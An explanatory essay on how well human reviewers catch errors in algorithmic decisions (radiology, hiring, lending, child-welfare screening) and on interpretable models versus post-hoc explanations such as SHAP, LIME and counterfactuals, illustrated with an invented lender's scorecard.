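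A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study in which the AI missed cancers. The radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that at least part of the effect arises before reviewers judge whether to trust the system, because they cannot weigh evidence they have not looked at.

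### Recruiters and lenders

Reviewers can also override a system's advice often and still fail to correct its errors. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), an experimental study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would prevent discrimination in hiring and lending.

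In February 2023, researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which each person received a loan, saw it triple and chose how much to repay. They used the results to train machine-learning models to predict how an applicant would perform. A "generic" model used each person's gender, nationality, age, education, income and interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

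That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. A third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the professionals which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

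The professionals followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one, and followed neither very closely. Even when a model's overall grade favoured one applicant by two points, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the model every time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own summary, said they "largely ignored AI advice".

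The generic model still changed who they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women, and the model also pushed their choices against Italians. The fair model removed the bias against men but did not reduce the nationality bias. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow a system even when it performs well) rather than automation bias. But a reviewer who follows little of a biased system's advice can still pass on some of its bias. Frequent overrides do not protect against a system's errors if reviewers are hardly more likely to override it when it is wrong.

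The professionals in the experiment had very little information with which to correct the models. The researchers deliberately showed them the same facts about each applicant that the generic model used. Outside the experiment, a recruiter could also read a CV or phone a referee. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the participants, who said that their value lay in judging a candidate's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do.

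In a later hiring experiment at the University of Washington, by contrast, participants' choices followed the bias in simulated AI suggestions. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the five candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race.

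The equal credentials may help explain the difference. Barot notes that a system's suggestion probably influences people most when they are unsure what to decide. Someone choosing among equally qualified candidates has no strong reason to prefer one, so even a weak suggestion can determine the choice. This explanation is speculative because the two experiments also differed in participants, tasks and payments.

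### Combining people and systems

The results so far come from a few tasks. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Most used systems that predict or classify, and in over 95% of the human-AI combinations a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

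People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI performed better alone, with a g of −0.23. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which allows results from different tasks to be compared.

To find out whether reviewers reduce errors, a deployer should compare the system's results with and without them. The answer depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. When the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when people were better, it outperformed either alone (g = 0.46).

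Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks that one research team tested using the same set-up and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In the first task, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In the second, people classified images of birds and were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

These figures also put limits on h and f. To raise accuracy on the bird task from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers, and more if they spoiled any right ones. On the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 5% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. That would make human oversight less effective in lending, because firms tend to automate decisions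 when they believe the software predicts better than their staff.

The average may not apply to a particular deployer. Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose to study may not represent how organisations use AI. A firm may also have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved even if the system would be more accurate alone.

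Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had covered 420 papers on generative AI (AI that produces content such as text) as of 26 October 2026, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

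### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

Green (2022) concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what oversight policies ask of them. An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced more encouraging evidence from a deployed system.

The county runs a child-welfare hotline, where screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 it gave them a statistical tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. The tool labelled an investigation "mandatory" if the predicted risk of a child being removed from home was high, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close one of these reports.

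The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done up to December 2017.

The screeners chose not to investigate 34% of the reports labeled as mandatory, overriding the label. When the label was a mistake, they overrode it 43% of the time.

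The screeners were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the others. They were just as likely to investigate reports that should have been mandatory even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Social workers' later decisions support these choices. Among the investigated reports in the same 11–15 range, they opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

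The screeners seem to have used the tool's scores without letting them replace what they knew about the case. Ignoring the scores would also have kept them from repeating the tool's mistakes, but their choices changed after they got the tool in August 2016. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after, but among reports whose correct score would have made them mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

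De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare the screeners' decisions only with the model's correct score, which is itself an estimate of risk. A screener who investigated a wrongly scored report may still have been right to do so. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and the screeners showed no clear sign of noticing when a score was too high, except at the top of the scale. The evidence shows that reviewers can limit the damage from a faulty score, but it does not give a reliable measure of h or f.

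Evidence from the courts is less reassuring. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 working paper by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received risk scores. Racial gaps in detention grew after the scores were introduced, partly because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Researchers also studied sentencing recommendations in Maryland that people had miscalculated. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones when the offence was violent.

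### Why reviewers in one setting do better than in another

The hotline screeners had information that the tool lacked. They heard the call and could look up the family's records directly, so they could find the correct history even when the tool had replaced it with a zero. The loan officer who reads payslips is in a similar position if the software never used them. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, had no second source.

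Access to information is not enough, though. The radiologists could see the whole mammogram and still followed wrong suggestions. The screeners had learned to make decisions from the raw records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this may have helped them, and ask whether people who started the job afterwards would do as well. If not, a deployer's reviewers could become less effective as experienced staff leave, even if the software and procedures stay the same.

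Reviewers also need enough time. According to Barot, people who have very little time to decide tend to follow the system to save mental effort. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Faas and colleagues studied how people experience oversight, so their work does not show which approach catches more errors.

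A reviewer may notice an error but not correct it if her organisation discourages overrides. The EDPS describes how Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had excessive workloads and no clear guidelines on when to override.

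*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment from the early 2020s in which 181 recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs with algorithmic recommendations. Dell'Acqua argues in the paper that people put less effort into checking as the AI becomes more accurate. People might then make worse decisions with a more accurate system than with a less accurate one. Under the break-even formula, loan officers already need a higher ratio of h to f to be useful when the lender's software improves. If they also relax, h will fall, making that ratio harder to reach.

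People don't always learn from experience which outputs to distrust. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Others become too distrustful after seeing an algorithm make a mistake. Barot describes forecasting experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, in which people who had seen an algorithm err chose human forecasts instead, although these had up to twice as many errors.

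Loan officers get especially poor feedback. An officer eventually learns from missed payments that she wrongly accepted an applicant, but she never learns that she wrongly refused one, because nobody sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid that loan. An officer who learns only from the mistakes she can see will tend to become stricter, and h may fall for wrong refusals while she believes her judgement is improving.

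### What an override rate reveals

A higher override rate can mean worse oversight, although the rate is an attractive measure because deployers can easily count overrides. If the lender's officers correct 40% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct decisions, they make 295 overrides a month. If they wrongly override 3% instead, they make 485 and introduce more errors than they correct.

Two teams can also have almost the same override rate and very different results. Suppose a second team corrects only 20% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions. It overrides 290 decisions, five fewer than the better team, but ends the month with 590 errors, compared with the better team's 395.

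A low override rate can be more informative. If officers override just 50 of the 10,000 decisions, they corrected at most 50 of the 500 errors, so h is at most 10%. To calculate this limit, the lender has to know roughly how many errors the software makes.

An override rate is more useful when broken down. Allegheny County's overall rate of 34% would have revealed little about the screeners, but they overrode wrong labels at a higher rate, which showed that their overrides had some connection with the tool's mistakes. In Kentucky, comparing overrides by race revealed a pattern that a statewide rate would have hidden. The lender could compare its officers, or check whether overrides become rarer late in the day.

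It is hard to measure how often reviewers correct errors, mainly because deployers often don't know which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that automation bias is difficult to prove in a particular case because, for many decisions, it is hard or impossible to identify what an unbiased person would have decided. They also point out that its causes can be technical, psychological, social or organisational, so a low override rate would not show whether the problem lay with the reviewer, the screen or the manager.

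### Second reviewers and planted errors

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026 for EU institutions, lists override frequency and the rate at which reviewers detect errors among the indicators that organisations should track. If people constantly have to step in to prevent harm, the checklist says the organisation should not put the system into use until it has dealt with the risks.

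For high-stakes decisions, the checklist calls for more than one person to review the case independently, with a formal procedure for settling disagreements. The value of a second reviewer depends heavily on that procedure. Suppose two officers each correct 40% of errors and spoil 3% of right decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the lender changes a decision only when both officers would overturn it, about 429 errors remain. If either officer can overturn it alone, about 740 remain, because together they spoil many more right decisions.

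The lender could save time by having a second officer review only the 485 decisions that the first one wants to change. If she judges 80% of those correctly, she will keep 160 of the 200 good overrides and 57 of the 285 bad ones. That leaves 397 errors, including 300 that the first officer missed and she cannot correct. Allegheny County's approval rule had the same limitation, since supervisors had to approve a decision to close a report labeled mandatory, but not a decision to follow the label.

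Two officers who start from the software's answer may well make the same mistakes. Barot therefore favours arrangements in which a person forms a view before seeing the system's output, or in which a person and the system decide separately and a third party settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer was the system's. In the first arrangement, the person may be reluctant to change her mind, so Barot thinks it works best when her view is not yet firm. One experiment in her review, by Gaube and colleagues (2021), gives some indirect support. Doctors' diagnoses were better when the advice they received was better, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. They may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed their own opinion. If so, telling reviewers to be wary of AI would not address the cause.

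Evidence for the other ways of organising the work is limited. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments had given people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their positive average effect could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, but they caution that other features of those experiments could explain this. Training may also help. Barot describes 2022 work in which Mozannar and colleagues showed people examples of questions on which a language system was reliable or unreliable. Afterwards, these people were better at deciding when to leave the answer to the system.

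The EDPS checklist also recommends a maximum workload per shift, periodic tests of how reviewers decide without the system, and audits of a fixed share of decisions, such as 10%, including both approvals and refusals. The EDPS says these measures could make oversight more effective but does not report trials of them.

The lender's most direct test is to plant errors. It could insert made-up files with decisions it knows to be wrong and count how many the officers catch. It could then estimate h without waiting years to see who repays. The EDPS says that such tests must not affect real people or harm the reviewers' performance. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the estimate too high.

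The lender would also need to plant correct decisions, because whether its officers help or harm depends strongly on f. A hundred wrong files are enough to estimate h to within about ten percentage points. But among a hundred correct files, officers with an f of 1% would spoil one on average and officers with an f of 3% would spoil three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To tell them apart reliably, the lender would need about 1,000 correct files, or a tenth of what the officers review in a month.

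## Interpretable models and explanations added afterwards

A loan officer who suspects that a score is wrong may want to know how the software produced it. With the scorecard, she can read the formula that produced the 53. The scorecard is an interpretable model, which means that its own calculation serves as the explanation. She cannot follow the 400-input model in this way, so she needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output.

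The lender could also publish the 400-input model's code, or documents about its training data and test results. Neither would make the model interpretable. The applicant could find out which inputs the model uses and how often it is wrong, but she still could not trace how the model produced her refusal.

Disclosure helps more when secrecy is the only obstacle. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company that owns COMPAS keeps the model secret, but Rudin concludes from the documentation that the model would be interpretable if disclosed.

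### When a person can follow a model

A model is linear if each extra unit of an input changes the output by the same amount. It is monotonic if raising an input never moves the output in the wrong direction; for example, a higher income never lowers the score. If a lender's formula adds the same number of points for each year in the same job but stops after ten years, it is monotonic but not linear. A sparse model uses few inputs or rules. A person can simulate a model if she can work out its output by hand from an applicant's data in a reasonable time.

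| Model | Linear | Monotonic | Sparse | Can a person simulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with three terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear formula with 400 inputs | Yes | Yes | No | Only with a lot of patience |
| Decision tree with 7 questions | No | Easy to check | Yes | Yes |
| Decision tree with 1,023 questions | No | Hard to check | No | Only for one applicant at a time |

A deep decision tree can be impossible to interpret as a whole even when each decision is easy to trace. If each applicant answers three questions, the tree has at most seven questions and eight possible endings, and a person can understand all of it. If each applicant answers ten, the tree can have 1,023 questions and 1,024 endings. An officer can still trace one applicant's path, but would have to compare hundreds of branches to find out whether a higher income ever counts against an applicant.

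The change doesn't happen at an exact number of questions. Rudin cites an old estimate that people can hold seven things in mind at once, give or take two, which would put the limit closer to the small tree. She also describes a model that uses short individual explanations. A lender could keep a list of several hundred reasons for refusal, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The list would be too long to grasp, but a refused applicant would need to see only the one reason that applied to her.

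Developers can build the preference for small models into training by searching for the model with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size

Here λ is the accuracy worth giving up to make the model one rule shorter. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. At the invented lender, one percentage point would be 100 decisions a month.

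A model's size is only a proxy for how easily a person can understand it. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used tree size and the number of terms in their comparison of sixteen interpretable methods, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, because they saw no objective way to compare interpretability between different kinds of model. Interpretability is a matter of degree, as the Dutch regulator's scale from insightful to opaque models implies.

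### Two explanations of one refusal

Post-hoc methods are easiest to understand on a model that is already interpretable, because the reader can check the explanation against the model's formula. The scorecard that gave the refused applicant 53 points is such a model.

A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. Suppose the lender's average applicant earns €35,000, owes €4,000 and has held their job for five years. That gives a score of 70 − 12 + 20 = 78, so the refused applicant scored 25 points below average.

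| Input | Her figure | Average | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 35 | 2 × (30 − 35) | −10 |
| Debt (thousands of euros) | 5 | 4 | −3 × (5 − 4) | −3 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 4 × (2 − 5) | −12 |
| Total | | | 53 − 78 | −25 |

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. She needed seven more points to reach 60. She would have got them with €3,500 more income, about €2,333 less debt or 1.75 more years in the job. A combination would also have worked, such as €2,000 more income and €1,000 less debt.

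The attribution compares her with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with the cut-off. If the lender lowered its cut-off to 50, it would accept her, but her attributions would not change. If the average applicant owed €8,000 instead of €4,000, her attribution for debt would change from −3 to +9. Her debt would seem to count in her favour, though she would still have 53 points and would need the same changes to get the loan.

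This matters if she uses the wrong explanation to decide what to do. Debt accounts for only three of the 25 points, yet paying off €2,333 may be her quickest way to a loan. Time in the job accounts for the most points, but she can only wait for it to increase.

### SHAP, LIME and the search for a counterfactual

Attribution methods for opaque models have to work from the model's outputs, because there are no weights to multiply. The two best known are SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, and LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016.

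SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The attribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every group S of the n inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a comparison group. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input j switches to her value. The first bracket is a weight. If one switched the inputs to her values in a random order, it would be the probability that exactly those in S came before j.

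The order makes no difference on the scorecard. Switching income from 35 to 30 always lowers the score by ten points, so income's Shapley value is −10, as in the table.

The order matters if inputs interact. Suppose the lender takes a further 12 points off anyone who earns less than €32,000 and has been in the job for less than three years. The applicant now scores 41, which is 37 points below an applicant with the average figures. If her income switches before her time in the job, the score falls by ten points. If it switches afterwards, the penalty also applies and the score falls by 22. Each happens in half of the possible orders, so the attribution for income is −16. By the same calculation, time in the job gets −18, and debt stays at −3. The formula splits the penalty equally between the two inputs that caused it.

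Three inputs form only eight groups, but 400 inputs form more than 10¹²⁰, so general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the values from a sample.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each one and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. On the scorecard, a basic version would recover the weights 2, −3 and 4. On a complicated model, the formula is an approximation that may hold only for applicants similar to this one.

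A counterfactual is the solution to an optimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 60 and x′ ∈ A

Here x is her actual data, x′ is the altered data, f is the model, and A contains the possible changes, which would exclude becoming younger. The function d measures the size of a change, and the answer depends heavily on how the lender defines it. If d simply adds up the changes in thousands of euros and in years, the nearest counterfactual is 1.75 more years in the job, because 1.75 is less than 2.33 or 3.5. If the lender records time in months, the same change counts as 21, and paying off debt becomes the nearest option, even though nothing about the applicant has changed.

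Rudin argues that d should measure how hard a change would be for the applicant, as the applicant herself would judge it. A lender can hardly know whether she would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job, and she may misjudge this herself until she tries. The change described in a counterfactual is also sufficient but not necessary to get a different decision, so an applicant who sees only one counterfactual may wrongly think she has no other option.

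### Rudin's argument

Rudin first argues that post-hoc explanations are not faithful to the model. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be equal to the model, and nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that always predicts the model's output can be wrong about how the model works. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears not to be linear and may depend on race only through its correlation with those two factors. A substitute model could predict the scores well by using race where COMPAS used something correlated with it.

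This premise applies most clearly to explanations that try to reproduce a whole model, which a counterfactual doesn't do. If the software accepts the same application with €3,500 more income, the statement that she would have been accepted with €3,500 more is exactly true, however complicated the model. Though true, it leaves out most of what the model does, and Rudin has a separate objection to explanations that omit too much.

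Rudin's second premise is that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones. She makes this claim mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for income and debt. Her example is a 2018 competition run by the credit-score company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it afterwards, but one team submitted an interpretable model and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

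She also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. In her earlier work on predicting electrical failures in New York, changing the algorithm on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the model helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin concludes from these premises that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She admits that they can take more computing time and expertise to build, but argues that the harm from a flawed model outweighs this. Interpretable models also make it easier to combine a score with other information. For instance, COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current offence is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot tell how far to adjust the score.

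Rudin's main policy proposal is weaker than the title of her paper suggests. She considers forbidding an opaque model in certain high-stakes uses when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker alternative would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were. Both would allow an opaque model that performed better than the interpretable ones, though Rudin said she had not yet come across a high-stakes use that needed an opaque model.

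### Three rules for predicting arrests

Rudin's best-known evidence comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which Angelino and colleagues published in 2018. It searches for the best short list of if-then rules. Using data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this model for predicting whether someone would be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
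- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of a three-factor model on the same data. A longer form also creates more chances for typing errors. If staff enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 factors contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

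Anyone who reads the list's four lines can find oddities in it. For a woman with two prior offences, it predicts no arrest if she is 19, an arrest if she is 22 and no arrest if she is 25. It also predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record. A court might reject the model for either reason.

The comparison is weaker evidence that interpretable models match the best opaque ones, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys rather than with machine learning. The rule list may therefore have equalled a weak model. However, Rudin cites two earlier studies, from 2013 and 2017, which found that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

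### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. When data is limited, many different models usually fit it almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models, which will be both interpretable and accurate.

Rudin argues that a large set of accurate models is likely to contain a simple one, but does not claim to prove it. A set could contain thousands of complicated models and no simple one. Her evidence that such sets are large is that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

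Formulas that predict repayment equally well can also reach different decisions about the same applicant. Suppose the lender also records how long people have lived at their address, and that for most applicants this is close to their time in the job. A formula that gives four points per year at the address might then predict repayment as well as the original. If the refused applicant has lived at her address for five years, the second formula gives her 60 − 15 + 20 = 65, and she gets the loan.

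Both formulas are interpretable, and each is a faithful explanation of its own result, but neither explains why the lender used the one by which she was refused. Rudin regards the freedom to choose between models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. That advantage depends on someone considering the alternatives and having a reason for the choice.

### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

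The strongest interpretable models for tabular data are more flexible than a scorecard. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so the first €10,000 of debt might matter less than the second. The output is the sum of the curves, and a person can look at each one separately. An explainable boosting machine is a model of this type that can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

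*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer et al., 2024) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used machine-learning models on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Opaque models had a clear lead in a larger comparison. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets, kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks and tested sixteen methods on them. It scored the methods with Elo ratings, which come from chess and are based on how often one competitor beats another.

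| Method, after tuning and combining several versions | Elo rating | Average amount by which the best method's error was lower |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network (highest rated) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

A gap of 277 Elo points means that the neural network should beat the explainable boosting machine about 83% of the time. Elo ratings do not measure the size of the wins, so a method can rate highly by winning often by tiny margins. The last column shows that not all the margins were tiny, although the errors it measures are not simply counts of wrong decisions.

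Opaque models have improved since then. Tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables before making predictions about a new one, now have very high ratings. On the November leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods on the same 51 datasets, Kumo-Tabular had a rating of 1,957 and TabPFN-3.5 had a rating of 1,859. The developers' own report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), gives their model a rating of 1,866. Ratings depend on which methods are compared, so these figures do not show exactly how much the lead has grown.

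Results averaged over many datasets may not hold for a single one. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models trained to recognise which of 442,067 Americans in a health survey had ever had a heart attack. Given one random person who had had a heart attack and one who had not, the explainable boosting machine ranked the first higher 84.3% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the best foundation model and about 84.1% for ordinary logistic regression, a linear method.

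The choice of data made much more difference. Earlier research had often reported figures of about 89%. Bin Tareaf and colleagues reproduced this with all ten models when they included an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which usually come after a heart problem. Without those inputs, every model lost about five percentage points. This fits Rudin's view that work on the data can matter more than the choice of algorithm, though the evidence comes from one survey in one country, in which people reported their own heart attacks.

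Their results also show that an interpretable model can perform as unequally across groups as an opaque one. With a single cut-off, the explainable boosting machine detected 89.0% of past heart attacks among men but only 75.4% among women. XGBoost, an opaque model, had almost the same gap. The researchers reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing the interpretable model's curves and adjusting its starting score for each sex. Methods that also work on opaque models reduced it by about as much, but the edits left a record that an auditor can read.

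Other recent results are mixed. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the explainable boosting machine had a better average rank than XGBoost on one collection of datasets for predicting a number. Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking among interpretable methods for predicting which of two groups a case belongs to, which is closer to the lender's task. A lender would therefore have to try several before concluding that none is accurate enough. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity only in steps, so that developers can see what they gain each time.

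A model from an interpretable family can still be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and surfaces that explainable boosting machines learn are often so irregular that people cannot check them against what they know. His alternative permits only simple shapes. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairwise interactions and nearly as accurate as those with them.

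*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) offers a different compromise by changing the last step of a foundation model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases, with weights a person can inspect. On 55 datasets this version was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the strongest original version. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal, but not how the model calculated their similarity to the applicant, because that part is still a neural network.

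Rudin's proposed rule would need to define how small a difference counts as equal performance. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a margin of half a percentage point on their measure before they began. If an interpretable model gets one more decision in a hundred wrong, the invented lender makes 100 more mistakes a month. The lender could reasonably decide that is too many, or accept the extra mistakes in exchange for being able to find out that its model penalizes debt too heavily.

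Images are harder to explain this way, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and neither would a short list of them. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images. Her answer is a type of neural network, developed by Chen, Li and colleagues in 2018 and 2019, that compares parts of a picture with parts of known examples. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training data. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the measure of similarity is itself learned. Results on birds are also weak evidence that the approach would work for medical images.

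Text raises a similar problem. A scorecard that counts words in an applicant's letter is easy to read, but it may score "I have never missed a payment" the same as "I have missed a payment". The lender could have someone read the letter and record the number of missed payments for the scorecard to use. If a language model does the reading, the scorecard is still interpretable, but the opaque step has only moved earlier. Asking the language model to explain its reading produces another explanation that may not be faithful.

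### When attributions mislead

Attribution methods can disagree about the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and the study found no principled method they used to resolve them.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. On the scorecard, SHAP gives the applicant's time in the job a value of −12, her income −10 and her debt −3, and ranks them in that order. LIME recovers weights of 4, 2 and −3 for the same inputs, which would rank debt above income. Both are correct, because SHAP measures how far each input moved her score from the average, while LIME measures how much one more unit of each input would change it.

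Explanations added afterwards can also be wrong because of poor estimates. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested this on an interpretable model whose true ranking of inputs by importance was known. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. A general-purpose version of SHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its top ten inputs were in the true top ten. These rankings covered the whole population, so the test does not show how well either method explains one person's result.

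Even exactly calculated attributions may not show whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a complete and linear method can be no better than random guessing at predicting this for models as flexible as a typical neural network. SHAP is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output, as −10, −3 and −12 add up to −25. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have had alone.

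Changing the lender's treatment of income shows why. In the original formula, an income of €30,000 is worth 60 points and an income of €35,000 is worth 70. Suppose a second model gives the same points at those two incomes, but between them the points fall steadily to 57 at €33,000 and then rise steeply. Compared with an applicant who earns €35,000, the refused applicant gets an attribution of −10 for income in both models. With €1,000 more, she would gain two points in the first model and lose one in the second. The attribution depends on the points given at the two incomes being compared, but her question is about what happens near her own income.

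Requiring the model to be monotonic would rule out this surprise, but her score could still stay flat until she earns €34,000. She might then take the −10 to mean that a small pay rise would improve her score, when it would not.

The theorem is about what can happen across a broad class of models, and it does not mean that every attribution is misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most methods work correctly on linear models. But when they tested the methods on eight datasets of tables and images, they found that the failures also occurred in practice.

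*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when inputs are closely correlated and many models fit equally well, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, and doesn't refer to the sum of the attributions. In the lender's case, a faithful ranking puts time in the job above time at the address for the first formula and below it for the second, but a stable ranking would have to be the same for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it puts neither input first. The lender could report a tie, which would give the applicant a vaguer reason but one that doesn't depend on which formula the lender happened to choose.

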